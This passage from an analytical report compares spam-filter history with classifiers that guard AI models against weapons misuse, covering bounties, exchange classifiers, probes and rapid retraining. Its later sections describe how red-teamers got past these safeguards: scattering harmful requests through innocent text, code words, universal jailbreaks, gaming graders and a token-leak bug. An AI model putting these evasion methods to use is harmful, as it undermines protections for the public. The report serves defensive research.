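- **Attack:** the attacker operates freely because nobody has noticed him.
- **Detect:** the company has noticed him but is still preparing its response.
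- **Defense:** the response works, and the attacker has not yet realised it.
- **Mutate:** the attacker has realised it and is looking for a way around.

The attacker profits during the first two phases, so the company tries to shorten them and lengthen the last two. A faster response can justify using a less accurate classifier. Stein and colleagues would prefer a 2% false positive rate today, while an attack affects 1,000 users, to a 1% rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000.

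In one reported phishing attack, the attacker used a few stolen accounts to steal more. The system detected the attack in the eighth hour and started to respond at once. It could update simple counts within 15 milliseconds and more complex ones within 10 seconds, so most of the delay was in detecting the attack. User reports helped with detection, although attackers also tried to manipulate those reports.

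Facebook hid its response from attackers to lengthen the defense phase. Messages sent from an account suspected of phishing stayed visible in that account but were hidden from the intended victims, so an attacker who checked the account would think the attack was still working.

To lengthen the mutate phase, Facebook's engineers preferred signs that were hard for attackers to change. An attacker can easily reword a message, but to evade a filter that checks network addresses, he has to find new computers. Attackers did this by renting botnets and routing traffic through other people's machines. Facebook also required suspicious accounts to solve puzzles meant to be easy only for humans. A malicious program called Koobface got around this by showing the puzzle to the owner of an infected computer and warning that the machine would shut down unless he solved it, which many owners did.

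The system could act without human approval, but according to the Australian broadcaster SBS, a team of 30 people oversaw it. Ten years later, researchers at Facebook and two universities were still working on how to detect abusive accounts using signs that attackers could not easily manipulate (*Deep Entity Classification*, Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021).

### Why Gmail stopped relying on one text filter

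If a provider judges a message only by its words, the spammer controls all the evidence. Bursztein describes a spammer who exploited this at Gmail. He had noticed that when an email contained the same attachment several times, Gmail displayed only the last copy, so he filled an earlier, hidden copy with the names of reputable websites. The recipient saw an ordinary spam message, but the filter also processed the hidden names.

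This was a good-word attack, like those of Lowd and Meek, except that the added words didn't reduce the spammer's sales because customers couldn't see them. Gmail could close this gap, but any other difference between what the filter reads and what the user sees gives spammers another opportunity.

Gmail combines several systems in an *ensemble*. In 2018 it included a large linear classifier, a deep neural network and a *reputation system*, which judges senders by their past behaviour. The reputation system can still block a message that deceives the text classifiers. The benefit depends on the systems failing on different messages. If two filters each miss 5% of spam independently, together they miss 0.25%, but a disguise that fools both works as well as it would against a single filter.

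Sender reputation is not enough on its own either, because spammers can send through services that have good reputations. Pitsillidis and colleagues cite an estimate that about 10% of spam in 2008 came from webmail and other online services. In their informal check of a busy mail server in 2009, about 16% of the messages classified as spam came from senders with high reputations, and a single large webmail provider had sent nearly half of those. Blocking that provider would also have blocked a great deal of legitimate mail.

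Gmail's other measures make it harder for spammers to find a disguise that gets past the filter. Bursztein advised providers to reveal as little as possible about a filter's decision and to delay what they do reveal. For example, he said they should not return a confidence score, because an attacker could use it to tell whether each change was helping. He also recommended limiting how many tests one account or network address can run. These measures are a practical defense against Lowd and Meek's query attacks.

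A filter's decisions are harder to keep secret when honest users need to know about them. A spam filter can move a message to another folder, and the sender may never find out. Anthropic's fallback notices are fair to a biologist with a legitimate question, but an attacker can also learn from them whether the filter caught an attempt, which Gmail tries to hide from spammers.

### Whether the filters won

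Filters largely succeeded for users. By 2007, only a small fraction of spam reached people's inboxes. But spammers persisted, and the filters needed constant work. Between October 2002 and July 2003, SpamAssassin's developers removed 347 of its 655 rules and added 283 new ones. In 2007, filters trained on recent spam still performed much better than those trained on mail just a few weeks old.

The amount of spam sent is a poor measure of whether filters or spammers are winning. Microsoft's *Stopping Spam at its Source* (2004) suggested that the previous year's increase might mean spammers knew their profits were about to end. The security company Kaspersky reported that spam still made up 70% to 80% of email on the Russian Internet in 2006, with daily figures from 44% to 91%. Spam's share of email worldwide fell to a five-year low during 2012, and a Kaspersky article called email spam a dying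 business.

In *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years*, Wang, Irani and Pu (2013) examined 5.1 million messages from 1998 to 2013 and found instead that spammers kept changing their formats and subjects. Plain-text messages went from about half of spam in the late 2000s to more than 80% in early 2013. Many recent messages imitated account notices from social networks, a fraud that had been of little use before those networks became popular. The messages came from addresses set up to attract spam, so they show what spammers sent but not how much got past filters.

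Google's RETVec, a text-processing component announced in 2023, was designed to cope with misspellings and altered characters, the same kinds of disguise Graham had seen 20 years earlier. Language models can now also do the rewriting that he thought would take AI, so spammers no longer have to write the variations themselves. In the experiment by Afane and colleagues, such rewording made Gmail's filter less accurate on phishing. The experiment did not measure what Gmail's users received, but it suggests that filters with a long record of success against human spammers may not do as well against machine-written spam.

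The record also does not show how much of the success was due to filters. In 2003, while providers were improving their filters, Microsoft was suing spammers and helping the police, and the United States passed a law against deceptive commercial email. Over the next few years, many legitimate senders adopted authentication, which lets a provider check that a message comes from the domain it names. Wang and colleagues could not isolate the cause of a sharp fall in their archive in mid-2002, but they offered new spamming strategies, better filters and new laws as possible explanations.

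A company can partly separate these causes on its own service. Facebook withheld its response to some of the actions its classifiers flagged, then compared what happened with and without the response. For example, engineers could let through a friend request that a classifier had labelled as unwanted and see whether the recipient rejected it. This tests whether the classifier is right about present behaviour, but it cannot show what attackers would have done over several years without the filter.

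## What spam costs its senders, and how far AI misuse is similar

Spammers kept sending even when only a small fraction of their mail reached an inbox, so some people must have been buying. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) took over part of a working spam operation to measure how many people bought.

### Twenty-eight sales from 348 million messages

The operation was Storm, a botnet that advertised an online pharmacy and also sent messages that tricked people into installing Storm itself. Its operators sent instructions to some of the hijacked computers, which relayed them to the rest. Kanich and colleagues infected eight of their own machines, which became relays, and rewrote the instructions passing through them. The spam then linked to harmless copies of the pharmacy and the malware download, which let the researchers count visitors.

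| Stage | Pharmacy spam | Malware spam |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347.6 million | 123.8 million |
| Accepted by mail servers (estimate) | 82.7 million | 31.2 million |
| Visits to the website | 10,522 | 6,548 |
| Purchases, or people who ran the program | 28 | 541 |

The pharmacy spam produced one sale per 12.4 million messages or so, counting any visitor who reached the purchase page as a sale because the researchers took no payments. The orders totaled $2,731.88 over 26 days, or $7.86 per million messages. The malware spam produced one victim per 229,000 messages or so, 54 times the pharmacy's rate, perhaps because it didn't ask for money.

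Content filters caused only part of the loss. About three-quarters of the pharmacy messages never got past the receiving mail server, often because the address did not exist or the server refused the sender. To see what happened to the rest, Kanich and colleagues had Storm send spam to test accounts. About 1 pharmacy message in 15,000 reached a Gmail inbox and 1 in 58,000 a Yahoo inbox, while none reached a Hotmail inbox. But these three services accounted for only 16.5% of the addresses, and many smaller domains seemed to have no effective protection. Spammers can therefore still sell to people whose providers lack a good filter.

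Kanich and colleagues warned strongly against applying their conversion rate to other campaigns. With so few sales, chance alone could have made the total 20 or 40.

### When filtering makes spam unprofitable

Most pharmacy spammers worked on commission for an *affiliate program*, a business that ran the shop, took the payments and arranged delivery. Kanich and colleagues assumed that the spammer kept about half of each sale, or $3.93 per million messages. Sending a million messages through someone else's botnet cost just under $80, so a spammer who paid that price would have lost about $76 per million. Even if mail servers had accepted every message, and all of them had sold as well as the accepted ones did, total sales would have been only $33 per million.

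Storm's owners probably sold the pills themselves and paid nobody for delivery. The pharmacy spam went to almost exactly the same mix of email domains as the malware, which only the owners had a reason to send.

Large customers could also get much lower prices. *The Underground Economy of Spam* (2011), a study of the Cutwail botnet and a private forum for spammers, found retail prices of $100 to $500 per million messages. A botnet that could send 100 million messages a day rented for $10,000 a month, or $3.33 per million if used at full capacity for 30 days.

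Suppose email providers improved their filters enough to stop 90%, 99% or 99.9% of the pharmacy messages that had been leading to sales. The measured conversion rate already reflects the filters of 2008, so these reductions would be in addition to what those filters blocked.

| Further share stopped | Sales per million sent | Spammer's half | Result after renting at $3.33 | Spammer's half for the whole botnet, per year |
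|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $7.86 | $3.93 | $0.60 profit | $1.75 million |
| 90% | $0.79 | $0.39 | $2.94 loss | $175,000 |
| 99% | $0.08 | $0.04 | $3.29 loss | $17,500 |
| 99.9% | $0.008 | $0.004 | $3.33 loss | $1,750 |

A spammer who rents a botnet would lose his profit if filters stopped 15% more. The botnet's owner could withstand more filtering, because an extra message costs him almost nothing. The last column is based on Kanich and colleagues' rough estimate that the whole Storm botnet would sell $3.5 million worth of pills in a year. They guessed that running Storm cost about as much as two or three good programmers. An income of $175,000 might cover that in some countries, but $17,500 would not.

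The owner could also make up for a 90% loss by sending ten times as many messages. Kanich and colleagues report that content filters pushed spammers to send more, and by 2008 they were sending an estimated 120 billion messages a day. But the pharmacy campaign had already sent its 348 million messages to only 214 million addresses, so much of any extra mail would go to people who had ignored an earlier message.

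The affiliate programs also had limited room for losses. According to slides by Savage (2013), who worked on *Spamalytics*, direct costs took 70.8% of one program's revenue and indirect costs 12.8%, leaving a profit of 16.3%. If direct costs fell in line with sales and indirect costs stayed fixed, a 56% drop in sales would eliminate the profit.

On the forum, addresses at Gmail, Hotmail and Yahoo also sold for about half the price of other addresses, which *The Underground Economy of Spam* attributes to better filtering. The discount is surprisingly small if only 1 message in 15,000 reached a Gmail inbox. Other campaigns may have got through more often, or the buyers may have overpaid.

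### The few banks that handled the money

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the part of the spam business that would be hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion web links from spam over three months in 2010, identified the affiliate programs behind them and placed more than 100 orders. One order, for pills, began with an advertisement from the Grum botnet. A Russian company had registered the shop's web address, a computer in Brazil hosted the site, and a bank in Azerbaijan took the payment. The pills arrived ten days later from Chennai, India.

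A seller could easily replace most of these suppliers. A new web address could cost less than $1, and new hosting was available on demand. Banks were much harder to replace. A new merchant account took days or weeks to set up, and the 76 purchases for which the researchers had payment data went through only 13 banks. Three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American card issuers refuse certain payments to the banks that served spammers. A few undercover purchases could keep the list of banks up to date faster than the sellers could find new banks.

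Brand owners and card networks soon began a related effort. Brand owners bought counterfeit goods and complained about the merchant accounts that received the money. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed 40 affiliate programs over two years. A focused campaign devastated card sales of counterfeit software. Less careful efforts against pharmacies did less damage, although some programs closed and others completed fewer orders. Krebs on Security (2012) reported that accounts generally fell out of use within a month of a complaint.

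Losing an account hurt sellers partly because banks commonly held back 10% of a high-risk seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days, and a seller whose bank cut him off could lose all the money it was holding. A defender who struggles to recognise bad text may therefore do better to look for something else the attacker needs.

Spam costs other people far more than it earns. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that American firms and consumers bore costs of almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and their merchants took in about $200 million worldwide. The ratio, about 100 to 1, would be higher if the costs included other countries. Filtering can therefore be worth much more to society than the income it takes from spammers.

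### Comparing spam with AI misuse

AI misuse includes crimes with very different economics, so the table compares spam with two of them.

| | Email spam | Phishing written with an AI model | Weapons help from an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's aim | Money | Money | Usually harm |
| Successes needed | Many deliveries | Many victims, though one text may do for all | Possibly one good answer |
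| Harmful share of traffic | Up to 80% of email in 2007 | Small | Tiny |
| Harm from one miss | A nuisance | Usually limited | Possibly many deaths |
| Who reports a miss | Recipients | Recipients, but to their email provider | Hardly anyone |
| What else the attacker needs | Machines, websites, banks | Ways to send messages and use stolen passwords | Materials, equipment, skill |
| Can the defender retrain the writer? | No | Yes | Yes |
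| Can the defender close the account? | Only on its own service | Yes | Yes |

In all three cases, the attacker can test the filter and reuse whatever gets through. A jailbreak that works on many questions is useful for the same reason as a spam template that reaches many inboxes. Theory and experiments on evading spam filters therefore apply to AI classifiers too, at least broadly.

Harmful AI requests are harder to flag accurately than spam because they are much rarer. Only 1.9% of the hypothetical classifier's flags were correct at the invented AI service, but 99.99% would be correct if 80% of the traffic were spam. Email providers could therefore trust a filter's flag on a single message much more than an AI developer can.

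### Many deliveries or one good answer

A filter that stopped 99.9% of the remaining pharmacy spam would cut the botnet owner's income to $1,750 a year. It would be much less of an obstacle to someone who wants one dangerous answer and can keep trying. If the filter blocks a share $b$ of his attempts, and each attempt has the same independent chance, then the number he needs for a 90% chance of at least one success is

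$$n = \frac{\log 0.1}{\log b}$$

That is 22 attempts if the filter blocks 90%, 230 if it blocks 99% and 2,302 if it blocks 99.9%. At one attempt a minute, even 2,302 attempts take only about 38 hours.

Real attempts are not independent. A classifier that blocks one request will probably block slight rewordings of it, which could make the attacker's task much longer. But the attacker can also learn from each failure, which shortens the task.

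A person trying to grow a pathogen may also need answers to many questions, and he would have to recognise wrong answers, which some jailbreaks make more common. Suppose he needs 20 answers and the filter blocks 99% of attempts. If he has to find a new jailbreak for each question, he needs about 2,000 attempts on average. With a universal jailbreak that took 100 attempts to find, he needs only about 119. The filter's block rate is the same in both cases, so a developer also needs to know whether a jailbreak that works for one question will work for others.

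### Closing accounts

An AI provider can limit repeated attempts by closing accounts. If it closed every account after three blocked requests, the attacker facing the 99.9% filter would need 768 accounts to make his 2,302 attempts.

Email providers had a weaker version of this defence, since they could refuse mail from computers known to send spam. Of the 40,864 Storm machines that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on one widely used blacklist. Most of those were on it before Kanich and colleagues saw them receive orders to send spam, and half of the others were added within an hour and a half. Spammers responded by replacing machines, and a ban costs an attacker only as much as the replacement. According to *The Underground Economy of Spam*, a thousand new infections cost about $13 in Asia and $125 in the United States, and machines not yet on a blacklist sold for more.

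AI providers can do more than email providers could. They can see every request sent from an account, including those that no classifier blocked, and they can require payment details or proof of identity. Attackers who divide a task among several accounts make misuse harder to detect, but they have to get and maintain those accounts.

A wide safety margin makes automatic bans less practical because the filter also blocks harmless requests. When Anthropic's classifiers blocked nearly all biology questions at the launch of Fable 5, an honest biologist could have been blocked three times within minutes. Even at a false positive rate of 0.05%, a company whose software sends 10,000 harmless requests should expect five blocks. Before closing an account, the provider has to look at what it asked as well as how often it was blocked.

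### Who notices a mistake

Email users see the spam that gets through and can report it with one click, but they may never notice a legitimate message that the filter hid. With an AI model, the visible mistakes are mostly false positives. Someone who gets a refusal or a fallback notice in reply to a harmless question can complain, but someone who wanted a dangerous answer and got it has no reason to tell the developer.

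The developer may therefore loosen a classifier because of complaints when it is already missing too much. To find the misses, the developer has to pay testers, review accounts or generate its own examples. It has no equivalent of Hotmail's 100,000 volunteers a day, and the fast retraining that kept spam filters useful depends on knowing what to retrain on. One benefit of the lack of user reports is that attackers have fewer labels to corrupt.

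Phishing falls in between. Victims may report it, but to their email provider or bank. The report can improve the AI developer's classifier only if someone passes the message on to the developer and the developer can match it to an account.

### The cost of a miss

The right threshold for blocking depends on how much worse a miss is than a false positive. If a miss is $k$ times as bad, the developer should block a request when the probability that it is harmful exceeds $1/(1+k)$. If helping with one phishing email is ten times as bad as refusing one harmless request, the threshold is 1 in 11, or about 9%. If failing to block a weapons answer is 100,000 times as bad, the threshold is about 1 in 100,000. Email providers' high thresholds are therefore a poor model for a weapons classifier, though they may suit a classifier for ordinary scams.

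Adapting quickly is also less valuable when the first miss can do serious harm. A spam filter that misses the start of a long campaign can still stop most of it. If an AI model gives an attacker dangerous information, the developer can retrain its classifier the next day to protect against the next attacker, but the first attacker already has the information.

### Retraining the writer

Email providers could not change the software that wrote the spam, whereas an AI developer controls both the filter and the model that generates the text. The history of spam filtering therefore provides direct evidence of how filters perform under attack, but not of whether refusal training, unlearning or filtered pretraining data would have worked better.

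Spam filtering offers some indirect evidence about training-time controls, since spam filters are trained models. In the experiments, retraining filters on known disguises worked well against those disguises but gave little assurance about new ones. Adversarial training of a language model may have the same weakness, but a language model can draw on a much broader understanding of what a request means than a filter based on word weights can.

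Email defenders came closest to changing the sender when they closed the badly secured mail servers that forwarded anyone's messages. Levchenko and colleagues say that these closures, together with blacklists, pushed spammers towards botnets and other delivery methods. Similarly, a user whose model refuses a request might switch to an open-weight model without a filter. The parallel is loose because the other model's answers may be less informed, whereas a spammer's pitch was the same whichever machine sent it.

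### Which misuses are most like spam

Bulk fraud is the AI misuse most like spam. The scammer earns little from each message, needs many victims and depends on other services, so even an imperfect filter can make the fraud unprofitable. Phishing was already a large part of the spam business and was the most common type of campaign in the Cutwail data.

Still, the pharmacy figures may make phishing look easier to defeat than it is. Phishers steal passwords and don't need merchant accounts, so card networks have less power over them. Their response rates may be closer to those of Storm's malware spam than its pharmacy spam. AI could raise those rates further, and a tenfold increase would offset a filter that blocks 90% of messages.

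An AI developer's chance of stopping a scammer also depends on how the scammer uses the model. If he asks for one template and sends it a million times, the developer's classifier has one chance to stop him, while email filters have a million. If he wants a different letter for every victim, or a chatbot to talk to them, he has to use the model each time. The developer then sees a large volume of suspicious traffic, as an email provider does, and can act on it.

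Extortionists who break into computers are after profit, as spammers are, but their margins are not as thin. If working attack code is worth $10,000 to an extortionist, then even with a filter that stops 99.9% of attempts, each attempt is worth $10 on average. That is more than a million times what Storm's pharmacy earned per message. A block rate that would ruin a spammer may therefore have little effect on an extortionist's business.

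Of the kinds of AI misuse, help with weapons is the least like spam. The history of spam still helps predict how an attacker will respond to a filter, such as by testing it, reusing what works and moving to a less protected service. These tactics do not depend on what the attacker wants from the text. But spam filters succeeded under favourable conditions, with low profits for the attacker, free labels from users and little harm from each miss. A developer can use the methods of spam filtering in a weapons classifier, but should not expect the same results.

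The spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' game gives up once evasion is no longer profitable. A person who wants to kill many people may not care about profit, so a filter may stop him only when he reaches the limits of his time, money or skill. We cannot infer from spammers' sales figures how much of each he would use.

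## Controlled tests of classifiers that guard language models

Time is the easiest of those limits to measure. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research paid people to break a filter, recorded how long they took, retrained the filter on whatever got through and paid them to try again.

### A filter for injuries in stories

The researchers built a system that read three sentences of a story and added a fourth, which was not supposed to describe anyone being injured. A language model proposed sentences until a classifier accepted one. The choice of injuries was arbitrary, but they wanted a rule simple enough for contractors to recognise when the classifier had failed.

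Even before adversarial training, the filter cut the share of added sentences that included an injury from about 2.4% to about 0.003% on ordinary stories. Its very strict threshold also blocked about a quarter of harmless sentences, but readers hardly noticed because the model proposed another one. A chatbot's safeguard can't rely on this kind of substitution, because a biologist whose question is blocked does not want an answer to a different question.

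Contractors then wrote sentences that described injuries but that the filter scored as safe. The researchers trained the filter on these sentences, on machine-written paraphrases of them, and on more examples that contractors wrote using a tool. The tool highlighted the words that most affected the score and suggested replacements. In an informal trial, one contractor found an example every 20 minutes with the tool, but only one in three and a half hours without it.

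Contractors with the tool took twice as long per success against the final classifier as against the first one. The extra training made no measurable difference on ordinary stories, where each version missed two or three of 2,447 injurious sentences. A test on those stories alone would not have shown the improvement.

The researchers had hoped to do much more than double the attacker's time. According to Redwood's retrospective, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, the original aim was a system that never produced an injury, as far as anyone could tell. The attacks that beat the final classifier also worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. Retraining had therefore left old weaknesses that nobody had found yet, and had not created many new ones.

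The contractors had a big advantage over someone attacking a chatbot because they wrote the forbidden sentence themselves. A chatbot's user has to get the model to write something harmful that also passes the filter.

### Training a classifier from written rules

Ziegler and colleagues had people label their examples. Sharma and colleagues generated most of the examples for Constitutional Classifiers from a list of rules called a *constitution*. Under its rules on chemical weapons, the guarded model may explain the properties of household chemicals but may not help anyone acquire or purify restricted chemicals.

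A model without refusal training writes requests in every category on the list, along with harmful and harmless answers. The developers then translate these examples, paraphrase them, or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. Another model generates new attacks from descriptions of old ones. The developers also add harmless requests from contractors so that the classifier learns to recognize ordinary use. To cover a new danger, they can edit the list and generate new data.

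The first system's input classifier blocked harmful prompts and any attempt to agree on a code with the model. Its output classifier scored the answer after every token, predicting whether the complete answer would be harmful. If the score passed the threshold, the system stopped the answer. Users could therefore read an answer as the model wrote it.

### The first red-team tests

The best-known results for this design come from two systems. The first was a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it over two months and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They had to get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part and together spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

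Participants submitted 113 reports. Nine reports contained more than six of the ten answers with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's, but none contained all ten. When Sharma and colleagues required the same detail as an unguarded model, no report contained more than five answers, and the best participant got six across all his reports.

However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for it to be sold. The second system, which covered only chemical weapons, used smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted topics and recalibrated thresholds. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and compute by 23.7%. Sharma and colleagues tested it only with automated attacks. Of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% without the classifiers.

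The increase of 0.38 points was about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and it was not statistically significant. It also depended on the narrow subject. The improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic when it was applied to all four kinds of weapon.

Anthropic then opened a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the public for a week in February 2025 and invited people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them had a universal jailbreak, and another had one that Anthropic considered borderline.

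Two features of the challenge made it easier than a real attack. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have retrained them on the first successful attacks.

### Reading the request and the answer together

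Further testing showed that attackers could exploit the fact that one classifier saw only the input and the other only the output. They could get past the input classifier by scattering a harmful request through innocent-looking material, and past the output classifier by using code words.

In response, Cunningham and colleagues introduced an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt and the answer together. It required no special training, since they ran their existing input classifier on the growing conversation as well as on the opening prompt. This also helped with requests scattered in pieces, because the model often has to reassemble the pieces in its answer, where they are easier to recognise.

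The drawback was that replacing the old, small output classifier with a larger model raised the compute for the safeguards by 50%.

### Cascades and probes

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front of the main one, a two-stage arrangement called a *cascade*. The first stage can produce many false positives because anything it flags gets a second check rather than an immediate refusal.

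The small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. If checking an exchange with the large classifier takes 1 unit of compute, the cascade averages about 0.33 units for the first stage and 0.10 for the second, so the first stage accounted for about 77% of the total. The complete system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but newer models and more efficient software would have cut compute threefold without any cascade.

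Using a probe instead of the small classifier removes almost all of the first stage's computation. For each token, the probe computes a score $z_t$, which is a weighted sum of the guarded model's activations, using learned weights. For a guarded model with 27 billion parameters, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

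Single tokens can produce misleading scores, so Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on an average over the last $M$ tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

They averaged scores over $M = 16$ tokens. If one token scores 10, which strongly suggests harm, and the 15 before it each score −2, the average is −1.25, so one odd token does not set off an alarm. In live use they replaced this average with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because it needs only one stored number.

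The training labels caused another problem. A label describes a whole exchange, but a harmful answer may begin with exactly the same words as a harmless one. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate for those words, although there is nothing wrong with them. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave each position in the text a weight in training:

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

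With $\tau = 1$, the value used in the experiments, a position that scores −4 gets less than a thousandth of the weight of one that scores 3. The probe can therefore classify the opening of a harmful answer as harmless with almost no penalty, as long as it detects the harm later. A confident false alarm in a harmless answer gets nearly all the weight, which is appropriate because one flag is enough to stop a reply.

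On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the best probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks, nearly matching the larger of the two separate classifiers. The probe's mistakes overlapped less with that classifier's than the two classifiers' mistakes overlapped. Combining the probe with a classifier therefore worked better than combining two classifiers, for the same reason that Gmail benefits from using several kinds of filter. However, the attackers had not been trying to fool a probe. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific questions.

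In the final system, which guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, an exchange that goes on to the second stage gets a score that combines the probe's with the classifier's:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

An attacker who reaches the second stage therefore has to keep the combined score down, and fooling the classifier alone may not be enough.

### Four systems against paid attackers

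Cunningham and colleagues tested each design with a bounty programme in which attackers sought answers to eight weapons questions. They counted a *high-risk vulnerability* when one attack got answers to more than five of the questions and each answer scored at least half as many marks as an unguarded model's. The number of attempts varied between programmes, so they compared vulnerabilities per thousand queries.

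| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Per thousand queries | Time to discover | Relative compute | Live traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 27 hours (average of four universal jailbreaks) | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 100 hours (one universal jailbreak) | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 33 hours (average of high-risk vulnerabilities) | 27.8 | 0.036% |
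| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 30 hours (the only one) | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The discovery times do not form a trend, because they measure different things and participants reported the hours themselves.

The vulnerability rates are more comparable, but they are based on very few cases. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and there would be one or none by chance about 12% of the time. That calculation treats the queries as independent, although many came from the same people trying variations of one idea. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate. The evidence that exchange classifiers help is therefore stronger than the evidence that the final system is the most robust of the three.

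Neither the final system's 1,736 hours of testing nor the bounty on the cascade produced an attack that got answers to all eight questions at half the usual detail. But according to a footnote, experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. Without their findings, the cascade would have appeared to resist universal jailbreaks as well as the final system did.

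The improvement also depends on which system is the baseline. The final system used about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier, the most compute-intensive of the four, and about 29 times less than the separate classifiers. Anthropic reports in its summary that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% in early 2025 to 0.05%. Compared with the separate classifiers in the table, they fell by about a third, and the final system flagged slightly more traffic than the cascade. The 0.05% comes from a *shadow deployment*, in which the system scored real traffic without blocking anything. It counts every flagged query, including any that were flagged correctly.

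### How the bounty rules shape the results

Every question in these bounties was about weapons. A classifier for such a narrow subject can learn specific signs of danger and ignore everything else. The results are therefore weak evidence about fraud or hacking, where harmful and ordinary requests may look much more alike. The choice of questions matters even within the subject. In the first bounty, four reports got past the safeguards on the hardest question and more than 30 did on the easiest. Cunningham and colleagues also replaced four of their eight questions before testing the cascade, which makes the cascade harder to compare with earlier systems.

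Participants look for the attacks that earn them money. The most successful ones in the first bounty mainly exploited the grading. Some reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others produced very long answers that gained marks by including a lot of material. Sharma and colleagues thought many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores suggested. On the other hand, the programme paid out once an answer had half the detail of an unguarded model's, so a participant who reached that level had little reason to look for a better attack. Later programmes paid a small bonus for more detailed answers.

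Sharma and colleagues also tried to estimate real-world risk from the results. They imagined a project with many steps, where an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets only partial information. With ten steps, he would get detailed answers to all of them 0.6% of the time. This assumes that the steps are independent, which would be false if he had a universal jailbreak. It also assumes that he doesn't retry failed steps, though a patient attacker would.

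A filter can also fail because of software bugs. In the first bounty, one participant's apparent universal jailbreak benefited from a bug that let the system send up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Cunningham and colleagues later found similar faults and concluded that developers need to test the whole system as well as the classifier.

Anthropic designed the classifiers, chose the questions, built the grader and decided which reports counted. Independent testers have sometimes done better than Anthropic's bounty participants. For example, the UK AI Security Institute used an automated method to find universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers and against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. A determined group might also spend more than the maximum bounty of $35,000.

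### Updating a guard after one example

If some attacks will always get through, a developer can try to make each one useful only briefly. This is the aim of rapid response, the method that Huang and colleagues poisoned. Peng, Michael and colleagues (*Rapid Response*, 2024) measured how much an input classifier could learn from a single example. They used six kinds of jailbreak against three language models, each guarded by such a classifier. For each kind, they retrained the classifier on 1,000 machine-written variations of one successful attack, along with ordinary queries.

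Retraining cut the success rate of the same kinds of attack more than 240-fold. Lowd and Meek had also found that retraining a spam filter defeated the attack it had trained on. Peng and colleagues also tested modified versions that the classifier had not trained on, and the success rate of those fell more than 15-fold. They adjusted the threshold to avoid extra refusals, and refusals of harmless queries rose only slightly.

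Most of the benefit came from the variations. When the researchers retrained the classifier on repeated copies of the original examples, about 12% of familiar and modified attacks combined still succeeded. Retraining on all the variations reduced this to about 1.3%. The researchers also had a language model write text patterns for each attack, similar to those Judo generated for botnet spam. The patterns worked well on the original attacks but lost more of their effectiveness on the modified versions than the retrained classifier did.

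Peng and colleagues chose the modifications in advance, so nobody studied the updated guard to find a way around it. They also assumed that the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak soon after it happened, even though nobody is likely to report it. The developer might have a chance to recognise one in time if attackers usually try a jailbreak on something minor before using it for something dangerous. Peng and colleagues raised that possibility but had no data on how often it happens.

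At least one guard now goes through this cycle in production. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a small classifier (1.7 billion parameters) that learned from live traffic over six rounds. Each round began when the surrounding system confirmed a new kind of jailbreak or a harmful subject the guard did not cover. The current guard helped select the training data for its successor. Learning from live traffic may also let outsiders poison the guard's training data.

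### Retrained guards and new kinds of attack

An attacker who cannot use an old method will look for a different one. Two studies from 2026 therefore excluded whole families of attacks from training.

In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) set an automated attacker against a guard and improved both in turn. The attacker collected and combined jailbreak strategies, expanding its collection from 50 to 200, and the guard trained on the resulting attacks. The success rate of attacks from families left out of training fell from 54% to 26%. When the attacker kept its original 50 strategies, the rate fell only to 49%. Training on a varied and changing set of attacks therefore improved the guard's defense against unfamiliar ones much more, as *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* also found for influence campaigns.

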